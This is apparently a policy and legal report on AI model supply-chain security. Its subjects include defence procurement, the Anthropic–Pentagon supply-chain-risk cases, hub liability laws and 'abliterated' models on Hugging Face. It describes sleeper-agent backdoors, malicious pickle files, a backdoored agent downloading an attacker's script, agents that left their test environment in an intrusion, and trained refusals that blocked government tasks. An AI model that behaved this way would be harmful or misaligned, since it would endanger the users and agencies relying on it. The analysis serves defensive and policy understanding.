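| Model signing | Exposes an impostor if the user checks for the right identity | Shows who published the weights, but not how they behave | Detects changed files if the intruder can't sign as the publisher and the user verifies every file |
| Bill of materials | Helps to find affected products afterwards | Helps to find affected products afterwards | Helps to find affected products afterwards |
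| Revision pinning | Blocks later changes, but not a bad first version | Blocks later changes, but not a bad first version | Reliable only if the user also checks the files' hashes |
| Sandboxed loading | Limits what the code can steal or damage | Limits an agent's actions, but doesn't correct wrong answers | Limits damage from added code |
| Internal mirror | Useful if someone checks the model before copying it | Little protection, because checks rarely find backdoors | Protects copies made before the break-in |
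| Short-lived credentials | Reduce the value of stolen tokens | Little protection, except when an agent leaks credentials | Limit how long an intruder can use stolen tokens |

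## What is different for governments and defence bodies?

A government agency can pin, scan and isolate a model just as a company can. But it often holds information that rival states want, and some of its systems have to keep working during a war. It therefore has more reason than a company to ask who could change a model, monitor how staff use it or withdraw it.

### How public bodies get models

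The US Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War, gives its staff AI models through a shared website, GenAI.mil. According to the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the department opened the site on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, for use by military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists two later additions, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government.

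Most of the department now seems to use GenAI.mil. The site had more than 2 million users in one week, according to a September report (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), and OpenAI puts the department's workforce at 3 million (2026, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). Many of these people may use it only occasionally, since the number of "power users" is reported to be about half a million (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps have all made it their preferred platform for generative AI, according to an article on the website of JTNC, a military networking centre.

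An official told DefenseScoop that the department wants to prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. Offering three models helps prevent this, but staff reach all three through the same site. An intruder who took control of the site might be able to affect users of every model.

New models reach the site slowly. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming, and *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported its arrival on 31 August, after months of security testing. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs a separate shared service, USAi, for civilian agencies.

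Agencies also get models through commercial clouds that the government has cleared for sensitive data, and through contractors' products. Palantir's Maven Smart System, for example, combines military sensor and intelligence data and helps staff identify possible targets. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer Anthropic's Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies on Amazon's cloud. An agency that uses a contractor's system may therefore depend on a model developer it has no direct contract with.

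An agency can also download open weights, check them and copy them onto a network with no internet connection. It then depends on the same publishers and intermediaries as everyone else who uses an open hub.

### Who controls the model?

The answer depends mainly on whose machines the model runs on.

| | Supplier hosts the model | Cleared cloud hosts the model | Agency runs its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
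| Who can alter it? | The supplier, at any time | The cloud operator, or the supplier through a new version that the agency accepts | The agency, or an intruder in its network |
| Who can observe its use? | The supplier, within the limits of the contract | The agency and possibly the cloud operator | The agency |
| Who can withdraw it? | The supplier, at once | The cloud operator, or whichever government body runs the service | The agency |
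| How do patches arrive? | The supplier installs them | The supplier offers a new version, which the agency and cloud operator test | Staff find them, test them and copy them across |

A supplier that hosts its own model can repair a flaw for every customer within hours, but it can also change the model's behaviour just as quickly and add filters around it. The ordinary commercial version of Claude, for example, has safeguards that check requests as they arrive and can sometimes intervene. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to change this.

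That episode appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government that also gives an unusually detailed account of a model on a cleared cloud. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic supplies the model, but once it is running, the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the scoring system cannot block anything.

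A deployed Claude Gov model also doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. This account comes largely from Anthropic's head of public sector, who has an obvious interest in it, but the government submitted no evidence against it.

A cloud operator still administers the machines. It can normally stop a program running on them, and with enough access it could replace the program's files. The agency has therefore moved some of its trust from the model's developer to the cloud company. Sometimes these are the same company. Google develops Gemini and runs a cloud, so an agency that gets Gemini from Google's cloud does not have the separation that Claude Gov had.

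The sudden withdrawals of 2026 came from the government. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA immediately suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The health department told staff to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove the technology from its own systems, which suggests it expected the work to be hard. A shared service makes it easy to remove a dangerous model from many agencies at once, but it also lets one political decision remove a model that works well.

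When an agency runs its own copy of a model, nobody outside the agency can withdraw it. The agency can also retrain the model, for example to stop it refusing legitimate military requests. But the agency has to provide the equipment and specialists, and notice when the software needs a patch.

### What isolation stops

An isolated network prevents an attacker from sending commands to a model or receiving stolen data from it. It also blocks attacks that require downloading files, such as the one Pluto Security demonstrated against the transformers library, unless those files are already on the network.

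Code in a malicious pickle file can run without an internet connection, so it will run on an isolated network if a member of staff brings the file in and loads it without restrictions. It can't send secrets to its author from there, but it could delete files or alter other models that that person is allowed to change.

Some backdoors would also work on an isolated system, including the date-triggered ones in *Sleeper Agents*. An attacker who had planted a backdoor to make a military model give bad advice about a certain subject would not need to contact the model again. But isolation would have stopped Hu and colleagues' backdoored agent from downloading the attacker's script, though the agent would still have issued the download command.

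Known flaws can last longer on isolated networks. The public record of the transformers flaw appeared long after the fix, so administrators who waited for it would have left the flaw in place until late May, and then had to bring the new version in by hand. Isolation would have made this flaw harder to exploit, but the delay would have been the same for one that needs no connection.

Few useful networks are completely closed, because documents, software and updates need a route in. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion used such a route to leave their test environment.

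### Security rules for buyers

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the US government's system for approving cloud services. It sorts them into low, moderate and high levels according to how much damage a breach could do. The Pentagon adds its own scale of Impact Levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which Military Times (2026) describes as sensitive information that needs specific safeguards. Level 6 is for information classified up to secret. The models on GenAI.mil are approved for Level 5, so the site isn't meant for classified work.

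These approvals mostly concern the service around a model, such as who can log in and how the operator separates its customers. They matter a great deal for preventing break-ins but do little to show whether the weights contain a backdoor, so an approved cloud could securely host a harmful model. If an agency runs open weights on its own machines, FedRAMP doesn't apply, and the agency has to approve the system under its own security procedures.

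Claude had most of the government approvals available. It received authorisation for FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic also had a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting. Nine months after the June authorisation, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain.

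The annual US defence act, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, became law in December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a policy on the cybersecurity of its AI systems. Section 1513 requires a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys, covering risks such as poisoned data and tampering, and requires the Pentagon to bring the framework into its contracts. A supplier's duties under section 1513 depend on what the Pentagon writes into procurement rules and contracts. Section 1532 requires the Pentagon to keep AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, off its systems.

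Official guidance is more specific about files, though it isn't binding. The US National Security Agency published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024 with the cybersecurity agency CISA and partners including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It advises organisations to inspect an imported model in a secure development area before running it on their main network, and to use hashes and signatures to check where its files came from. Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, says that an organisation using a poorly documented model should record why it needs that model and what it has done about the risks.

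An agency that follows this advice would catch many careless or familiar attacks, but it would still have no reliable way to find a hidden trigger in a model's weights. The Pentagon used that uncertainty when it acted against Anthropic.

### The case against Anthropic

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil site and the Pentagon asked for permission to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused, although Hegseth had said that he would then declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

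Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February and made it formal on 3 March. He also ordered every company that does business with the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this order.

A four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, set out the reasons. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model was a "black box" that might hide biases or backdoors. He also treated the two restrictions as an attempt to gain a veto over operations. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in one operation, and the Pentagon took this as a further warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

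Anthropic answered that it had no technical means of interfering with a deployed model. It said the restrictions on weapons and surveillance were contract terms that it could not enforce through the software, and that it could not see whether the Pentagon was obeying them. It also argued that Congress wrote the supply chain laws for hostile states and saboteurs, and that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism.

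The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, his second declaration discussed only updates, and the government's lawyers later said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern. The government now argued that Anthropic might train its values into a new version and deliver it without telling anyone.

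This argument is technically better, because keeping the supplier out of the network does not change behaviour already in the weights. But it applies equally to Google, OpenAI and every other developer. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so the only difference was its distrust of Anthropic. The Pentagon could also have partly addressed the risk by keeping a version it had tested and refusing new ones, since a deployed model stays the same, though it would then have been using an ageing model.

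### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. Section 4713 of the code on public contracts, part of a 2018 law, refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Both require the government to determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

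| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because the law concerns covert sabotage and not open disagreement over a contract | Yes, and its motives don't matter |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
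| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, Anthropic had prompt notice and could respond afterwards |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, by two votes to one |

The courts disagreed partly because the wording differs, and an American supplier fits the term "any person" more easily than "adversary". But they also drew opposite conclusions from many of the same events.

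In California, Judge Rita Lin found no reason to expect sabotage. The Pentagon had praised Claude for two years while the same restrictions applied. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". By April the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with uses in cybersecurity. Lin concluded that the designation was retaliation for criticism. She also found that the Pentagon had never properly considered less intrusive measures, and noted that it could stop buying from Anthropic.

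The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave the Pentagon much more freedom to judge the danger itself. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks. It also thought the question about the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), two of the three judges had already suggested at the May hearing that distrust of the supplier, together with AI's unpredictability, might be enough.

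The D.C. Circuit's decision depended largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read it as skilful control, without implying bad intent. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law was about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a certain risk once it is willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, agrees with Henderson and supported Anthropic in court.

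Henderson's objection is persuasive as a reading of a security law, because a restriction that both sides signed is not a hidden function. The majority does have a practical point that software refusing an order causes a commander the same problem whether or not the developer meant harm. But the two disputed restrictions were written promises, while the refusals that the majority cited came from training. Even if an agency excludes one company, it still needs to test each model on its own tasks, whoever supplies it, to avoid trained refusals.

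### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in mid-November. Anthropic argues that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

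Until then, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under section 4713 stands. The court in California ruled against the section 3252 designation and against the agencies that had cut off Claude on the president's orders. Those agencies may use Claude again, but they can still choose another supplier for lawful reasons.

Contractors have had trouble working out what they must remove. Trade associations told the California court that some members' products sold to the government contained work made with Claude's help, and that those members had no clear guidance on what to do about it. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department said the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude for other customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software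 for a national security system. That answer did not cover section 4713. To comply with either section, a contractor without a bill of materials would first have to find out which of its products contain or call Claude.

### Why some states want their own hosting

A government outside the United States that rents an American model has to consider the US government's decisions as well as the supplier's. France is trying to reduce that dependence. In 2024 its armed forces ministry set up an agency for military AI and chose Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French company Orange to build a supercomputer for classified work. The ministry planned to house the machine at Mont-Valérien, outside Paris, and keep it off the internet. In January 2026 it announced an agreement to use models from Mistral, a French developer, on infrastructure under French control.

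With this arrangement, no foreign company can switch off a model that is already running or read the prompts in the ordinary course of business. France still depends on foreign suppliers for equipment, since Hewlett Packard Enterprise is American. French staff also have to check every model, dataset and software library they bring onto the machine, because a poisoned file would work as well at Mont-Valérien as anywhere else.

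## What does the law require of a hosting platform?

There appears to be no major security law written specifically for AI model hubs, so a hub's duties depend on how more general laws classify it. On a single day, Hugging Face may store a stranger's model, run a customer's model on its own machines and publish a new version of its transformers library. Each of these activities can put it in a different legal category:

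- A host of other people's content must usually respond when someone reports illegal material, but doesn't have to search for it.
- A cloud service must secure its own systems and report serious incidents.
- A software maker must fix flaws in its products and report those that attackers are using.
- A supplier of AI must follow rules about the model or application itself.

One company can belong to all four categories, so lawyers have to consider each service separately.

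Much of what a hub does for security is voluntary or required by contract. No law specifically requires Hugging Face to scan every upload for malware. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and promised to contact affected parties "as required". That phrase is the only reference to obligations in its announcement.

### The European Union

European law gives a hub the most detailed duties. The fines below are maximums, and where there are two figures, the higher one applies. Percentages are of worldwide annual turnover.

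| Law | When it could apply to a hub | Dates | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | It supplies software commercially | Reporting from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% |
| NIS2 | It provides a cloud service | National laws were due by October 2024 | €10 million or 2% for the most important companies, though countries may go higher |
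| GDPR | It handles personal data | Since May 2018 | €10 million or 2% for security and reporting failures |
| Digital Services Act | It stores users' content | Since February 2024 | 6% |
| AI Act | It supplies an AI model or system | In stages from February 2025 to August 2028 | €35 million or 7% for banned practices |
| Product Liability Directive | It supplies a defective product | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | None, but injured people can claim compensation |

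The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software that a business supplies for use on the customer's side. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that, under guidance the European Commission adopted in July, the law usually doesn't cover software that runs remotely on the supplier's machines. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects regulators to use it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

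A hub doesn't become responsible for other people's software just by storing it. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) states in its introduction that hosting products on an open repository does not in itself put them on the market. It is also unclear whether model weights count as software, because the Act defines software as computer code, which describes a Python file much better than a safetensors file full of numbers.

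Hugging Face's own libraries are a harder case. Free open-source software is normally outside the Act unless its publisher makes money from it, which Orrick notes can include using the software to sell something else. The transformers library is free and connects users to a platform that sells paid services. If a regulator decided this was enough, Hugging Face would be the library's manufacturer and have the full set of duties.

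Otherwise, Hugging Face would probably be an open-source software steward, an organisation that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy and cooperate with regulators, but regulators can't fine it under the Act. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* points out that one company can be the manufacturer of one program and the steward of another.

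Since September, a manufacturer has had 24 hours to give an early warning of a severe incident or a flaw that attackers are exploiting. It must send more detail within 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour report. The manufacturer must send these reports to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also tell affected users.

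The Act's wording suggests that stewards don't have to report until December 2027, when the article extending reporting to them begins to apply. The article that came into force in September names only manufacturers. TechTarget, however, reports that stewards had to begin reporting at the same time as manufacturers.

The reporting duty would not have covered every incident at Hugging Face, even if it had been in force earlier. Pluto Security knew of no victims of the flaw it found in transformers, so Hugging Face would have had no evidence that attackers were exploiting it. The July intrusion, which happened two months before the duty began, might have qualified as a severe incident. An incident is severe if it could lead to malicious code running in a product, and the agents had permission to change some of the company's source code.

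NIS2, the EU's directive on network and information security, covers cloud providers above a certain size. They must manage risks to their systems, including risks from suppliers, and report significant incidents within 24 hours, with more detail within 72 hours and a final report within a month. A paid service that runs models fits the definition of cloud computing well, but it is less certain that free public storage does. The details vary because each EU country writes its own version of NIS2, and many missed the 2024 deadline.

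The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a breach exposes personal data. The organisation that decides how the data is used normally has 72 hours to tell its data protection authority. A company that only handles the data on that organisation's behalf must inform the organisation without undue delay.

The Digital Services Act requires a platform to let people report illegal content and to deal with their reports. The platform isn't liable for a user's content if it doesn't know the content is illegal, or if it removes the content quickly after finding out. It doesn't lose this protection by choosing to scan uploads, but regulators cannot impose a general duty to monitor what users upload.

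A model that steals passwords would be illegal content in practice, because EU countries must criminalise the deliberate distribution of hacking tools. A pickle file that a scanner marks as "suspicious" usually wouldn't be illegal, so the Act didn't require Hugging Face to delete every model that Protect AI had flagged. The Act also does little against a persistent attacker, such as the one who published more fake Qwen2 models within days of a takedown.

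The EU's AI Act places the main duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models, on the provider. The law firm Freshfields explains that the provider is the developer, even if someone else hosts the model's repository. Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents and protect those models against attack, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These duties also apply to developers outside the EU, but a hub does not take them on by storing a model.

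Most people who modify models don't become providers either. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* says that modifying a model makes someone a provider only in some cases, and the Commission's usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power than that.

From 9 December, the Product Liability Directive lets people harmed by defective software claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. They can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for property or data used only for work. Companies can't claim. The directive excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a manufacturer that builds such a model into its product may have to pay for the harm it causes without being able to recover the money from the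 model's developer.

### The United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents most lawsuits that treat an online service as the publisher of its users' content, with exceptions that include federal criminal law and intellectual property law. The closest precedent for a malicious model may be *Diep v. Apple*, in which users lost cryptocurrency to a fake wallet downloaded from Apple's app store. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claims about hosting the app but not those about Apple's own promises of safety, which failed for other reasons.

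A hub has less protection for its own actions. Section 230 would not normally cover a claim that poor security let an intruder steal a customer's private model. Courts disagree about whether it covers recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one appeals court treated a platform's recommendations as its own speech, which section 230 doesn't protect. A victim of the fake Privacy Filter could use that ruling to argue that Hugging Face was responsible for putting the model on its trending list. That case would be weaker than the one against TikTok, because the list ranks models automatically by popularity instead of personalising recommendations for each user.

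The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose security practices are unfair or deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. It is deceptive if, for example, a company promises security it doesn't provide. The FTC used both arguments against the web hosting company GoDaddy, and in 2025 ordered it to set up a proper security programme. The weaknesses that Hugging Face disclosed in July could be evidence in a similar case, but a breach doesn't by itself prove that a company's security was unreasonable.

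Federal law imposes no general duty to report a hacked hub. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, would require covered organisations to report a major incident to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Reporting under this law is voluntary until a final rule takes effect, and CISA postponed that rule from October 2025 to May 2026. Companies listed on a stock exchange, however, must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

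All 50 US states require companies to tell people when certain personal information has been stolen, and since January 2026 California has normally required this within 30 days. These laws cover information such as identity numbers, bank accounts and, in many states, usernames with their passwords. They don't cover model weights, and a stolen access token may not qualify by itself. If a thief copied a company's private model, the hub could therefore have no duty under state breach law to tell anyone.

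### Britain and China

In Britain, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require larger cloud services to tell the Information Commissioner within 72 hours about any incident with a substantial impact. The maximum fine is £17 million. A bill introduced in November 2025 would require a first notice within 24 hours. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content from users. Its list of priority offences focuses on harms such as child abuse, terrorism and fraud, and doesn't include computer hacking. Britain's code of practice for AI security remains voluntary.

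Chinese law gives platforms less time to report incidents and more responsibility for what users upload. Under rules in force since November 2025, a network operator generally has four hours to report a serious incident to the provincial internet regulator, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. Platforms must also stop the spread of prohibited content when they find it, keep a record and inform the authorities. These duties would apply to ModelScope. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, effective January 2026.

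### One infection, several reports

Suppose a European company sells scheduling software. At 9:00 on a Monday, its engineers discover that a model from an American hub has run a password-stealing program. The thief has copied customers' names and telephone numbers, and could have changed the scheduling software.

| Who must report? | Why? | To whom? | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The thief took personal data (GDPR) | Its data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 9:00 on Thursday for the authority |
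| The company | It could have shipped malicious code (Cyber Resilience Act) | Its national CSIRT and ENISA, and affected users | 9:00 on Tuesday for the CSIRT and ENISA |
| The company, if NIS2 covers its sector | The incident disrupted its services or caused serious loss | Its national CSIRT or regulator | 9:00 on Tuesday |
| The hub, if an intruder replaced the file | Its own cloud service was attacked (NIS2) | The CSIRT or regulator in the EU country responsible for it | 24 hours after the hub finds out |

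If a stranger uploaded the model from an ordinary account, the hub probably has no incident to report, because its systems worked as intended. It must still deal with the model once somebody reports it.

The company would best protect other users by telling the hub at once, but doing so is mostly voluntary. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to report a flaw in a component to whoever makes or maintains it, which in this case is the attacker.

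The attacker should pay for the damage but will be hard to find, so the company will probably bear most of the cost. Its customers may have claims under their contracts, and people whose data the attacker copied can seek compensation under GDPR unless the company proves that it was not responsible in any way. The company may have insurance, but it can't use the Product Liability Directive to recover its own losses from the hub. If the model came from an ordinary account, the Digital Services Act will generally protect the hub too. That protection doesn't cover the hub's own poor security, so the company would have a better claim if an intruder had broken into the hub and replaced the file, although the terms it accepted when it joined might limit that claim.

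### What the terms of service disclaim

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) offer the platform and its content "as is" and do not promise that either is secure or free of viruses. Users download content at their own risk and are "solely responsible" for any resulting damage.

Under Hugging Face's terms of service, neither side is liable for indirect losses, such as lost revenue or data. Liability for other losses is limited to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, or $50 for a free service. A company that paid $2,400 could recover at most $2,400, even if a breach cost it millions. To recover more, it would have to prove fraud, gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Customers must bring claims in New York within one year. *Hugging Face Terms of Service*, a page from the automated tracker ConductAtlas, still showed the exclusion of indirect losses in May 2026.

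The terms also require users to cover Hugging Face's costs if a claim arises from their content or from someone else's use of their credentials. A publisher whose stolen token was used to spread malware could therefore have to pay those costs. The requirement does not apply if Hugging Face's own gross negligence or misconduct directly caused the claim. It has no exception for ordinary carelessness by Hugging Face, though a court might refuse to enforce it then.

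Hugging Face makes one useful promise about security, which is to use "reasonable and appropriate measures" to keep private repositories confidential. A customer whose private model was stolen could rely on this promise, and the FTC could treat a failure to keep it as deception. Large customers can also negotiate better terms in a signed order or services agreement, which takes priority over the standard terms.

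A contract can't reduce a regulator's fine or take away the rights of people who never agreed to it. European consumers can also challenge unfair terms in the courts of their home country. European businesses have fewer protections, so in practice most companies can only negotiate, buy insurance or accept the risk.

### Must a hub remove models without safeguards?

Hugging Face's terms allow it to delete any content it finds concerning. In early October 2026 it removed a version of the language model GLM-5.3 that an account called Audnai had published and advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker reported in November that Audnai still had several other models on the site described as "abliterated" or "unrestricted". One was another version of GLM-5.3 that Audnai said refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different publisher's version was described as built for offensive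 cybersecurity, and its creators said they had tested its ability to write ransomware.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. The company did not explain why it had removed one model and left similar ones online. It may distinguish models made for attacks from those that simply answer any question, but the second publisher's description makes that explanation hard to accept.

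The law requires much less than the policy, which is voluntary. A model that answers every question is not usually illegal in Europe or the United States. European countries criminalise distributing tools made mainly for hacking if the distributor intends others to use them that way. A model advertised for attacks fits that description more closely, and a precise complaint about one could oblige Hugging Face to decide whether it is illegal. In the United States, section 230 generally protects the company whether it removes such models or keeps them.

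Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in September, in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but argues that offering everyone a ready-made version without them makes misuse easier.

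The best argument for keeping unrestricted models is that defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers, such as testing whether a flaw can be exploited. Woodward agrees that the models are useful for this, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, though no figures accompany that claim. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not justify the risks, particularly since nobody can recall a model after its release.

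Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 to analyse the July intrusion, which supports part of the case for open models. But the company did not describe that model as having had its safeguards removed. The episode shows that defenders need capable models they can run themselves, but not that they need models that refuse nothing. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to explain how safeguards can be removed, favours a middle course in which people can adapt models without removing every protection.

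Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to create such material, or if such material is a foreseeable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

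Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, examined the source code of popular Hugging Face applications (Spaces) that produce images or video and found that only 3% had visible checks on their output last summer. The researchers also tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces, and seven of nine undressed a woman in an artificial photograph when asked. The code review relied on a language model and covered only checks written by each Space's author, so it could have missed protections elsewhere on the platform.

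The ban applies to AI systems, and Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* lists applications hosted on its site, called Spaces, as an example. The person who made a Space is therefore the most likely provider. But Hugging Face runs the application on its own machines, and regulators have not settled whether that makes it responsible too. A file of weights that nobody has built into an application is probably outside the ban. According to Brandstätter (2026), *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*, the European Commission was examining the findings in July but had not accused the company of breaking the law.

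US Senator Margaret Wood Hassan also asked Hugging Face how it checks Spaces and handles complaints. Her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), created no new duty. It cites a report that Hugging Face considered it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. A week later, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to produce such images. If the prototype works reliably at scale, Hugging Face could identify dangerous applications without reading every user's prompts, and would find it harder to argue that no reasonable safeguard exists.

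## Do market share and company value change what a platform owes?

A platform's market share and company value have little direct effect on its security duties. Laws that treat large companies differently mostly do so based on user numbers, staff numbers, turnover, or the harm to others if the company failed.

A platform's size can be measured by its reach, revenue or valuation. Its reach is the number of people and organisations that use it, directly or through someone else's product. Its revenue is what customers pay it in a year. Its valuation is what investors or a buyer would pay for the whole company, which depends mostly on the profits they expect.

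Hugging Face has many users and a high sale price, but it earns little per user. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, said it has more than 18 million users, and it earns about $150 million a year, according to Nolan (2026) in *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*. That is roughly $8 per user, whereas Nvidia has agreed to pay about $720 per user for the company.

A platform's reach is the best guide to how much harm a breach could do. OpenSSL, a free program, was widely used but would not have seemed valuable to investors. When researchers found its Heartbleed flaw in 2014, it encrypted traffic for much of the web, yet the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations.

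### What the laws count

| Law | What it measures | Threshold | Main duty above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Users | 45 million a month in the EU | Assess and reduce risks to society, and pay for yearly audits |
| NIS2 (EU) | Staff or finances | 50 staff, or over €10 million in both turnover and assets | Manage security risks and report incidents |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (EU) | Importance to others | Regulators judge how much financial firms rely on a supplier and how easily they could replace it | Accept direct oversight |
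| Digital Markets Act (EU) | Finances and users | €7.5 billion in EU turnover or €75 billion in market value, plus 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | Treat rivals and business users fairly |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Type of product | None based on size | Stricter checks for products with important security functions |
| California's privacy rules | Revenue and users | About $26.6 million in revenue, plus personal data on 250,000 consumers | Carry out yearly cybersecurity audits |
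| US securities rules | Whether investors can trade its shares publicly | None based on size | Report incidents that matter to investors |

None of these laws uses market share as such. A hub could have 90% of a tiny market and affect hardly anyone.

Hugging Face's revenue puts it well above the NIS2 threshold, if its paid services count as cloud computing. How close it is to the Digital Services Act's threshold is less clear, because its 18 million users are spread around the world but the Act also counts visitors without accounts. If Hugging Face crossed that threshold, it would have to study how its service spreads illegal content, including models that steal passwords, and show auditors what it had done in response.

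Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants 100 million users within a few years. The company may well reach that number.

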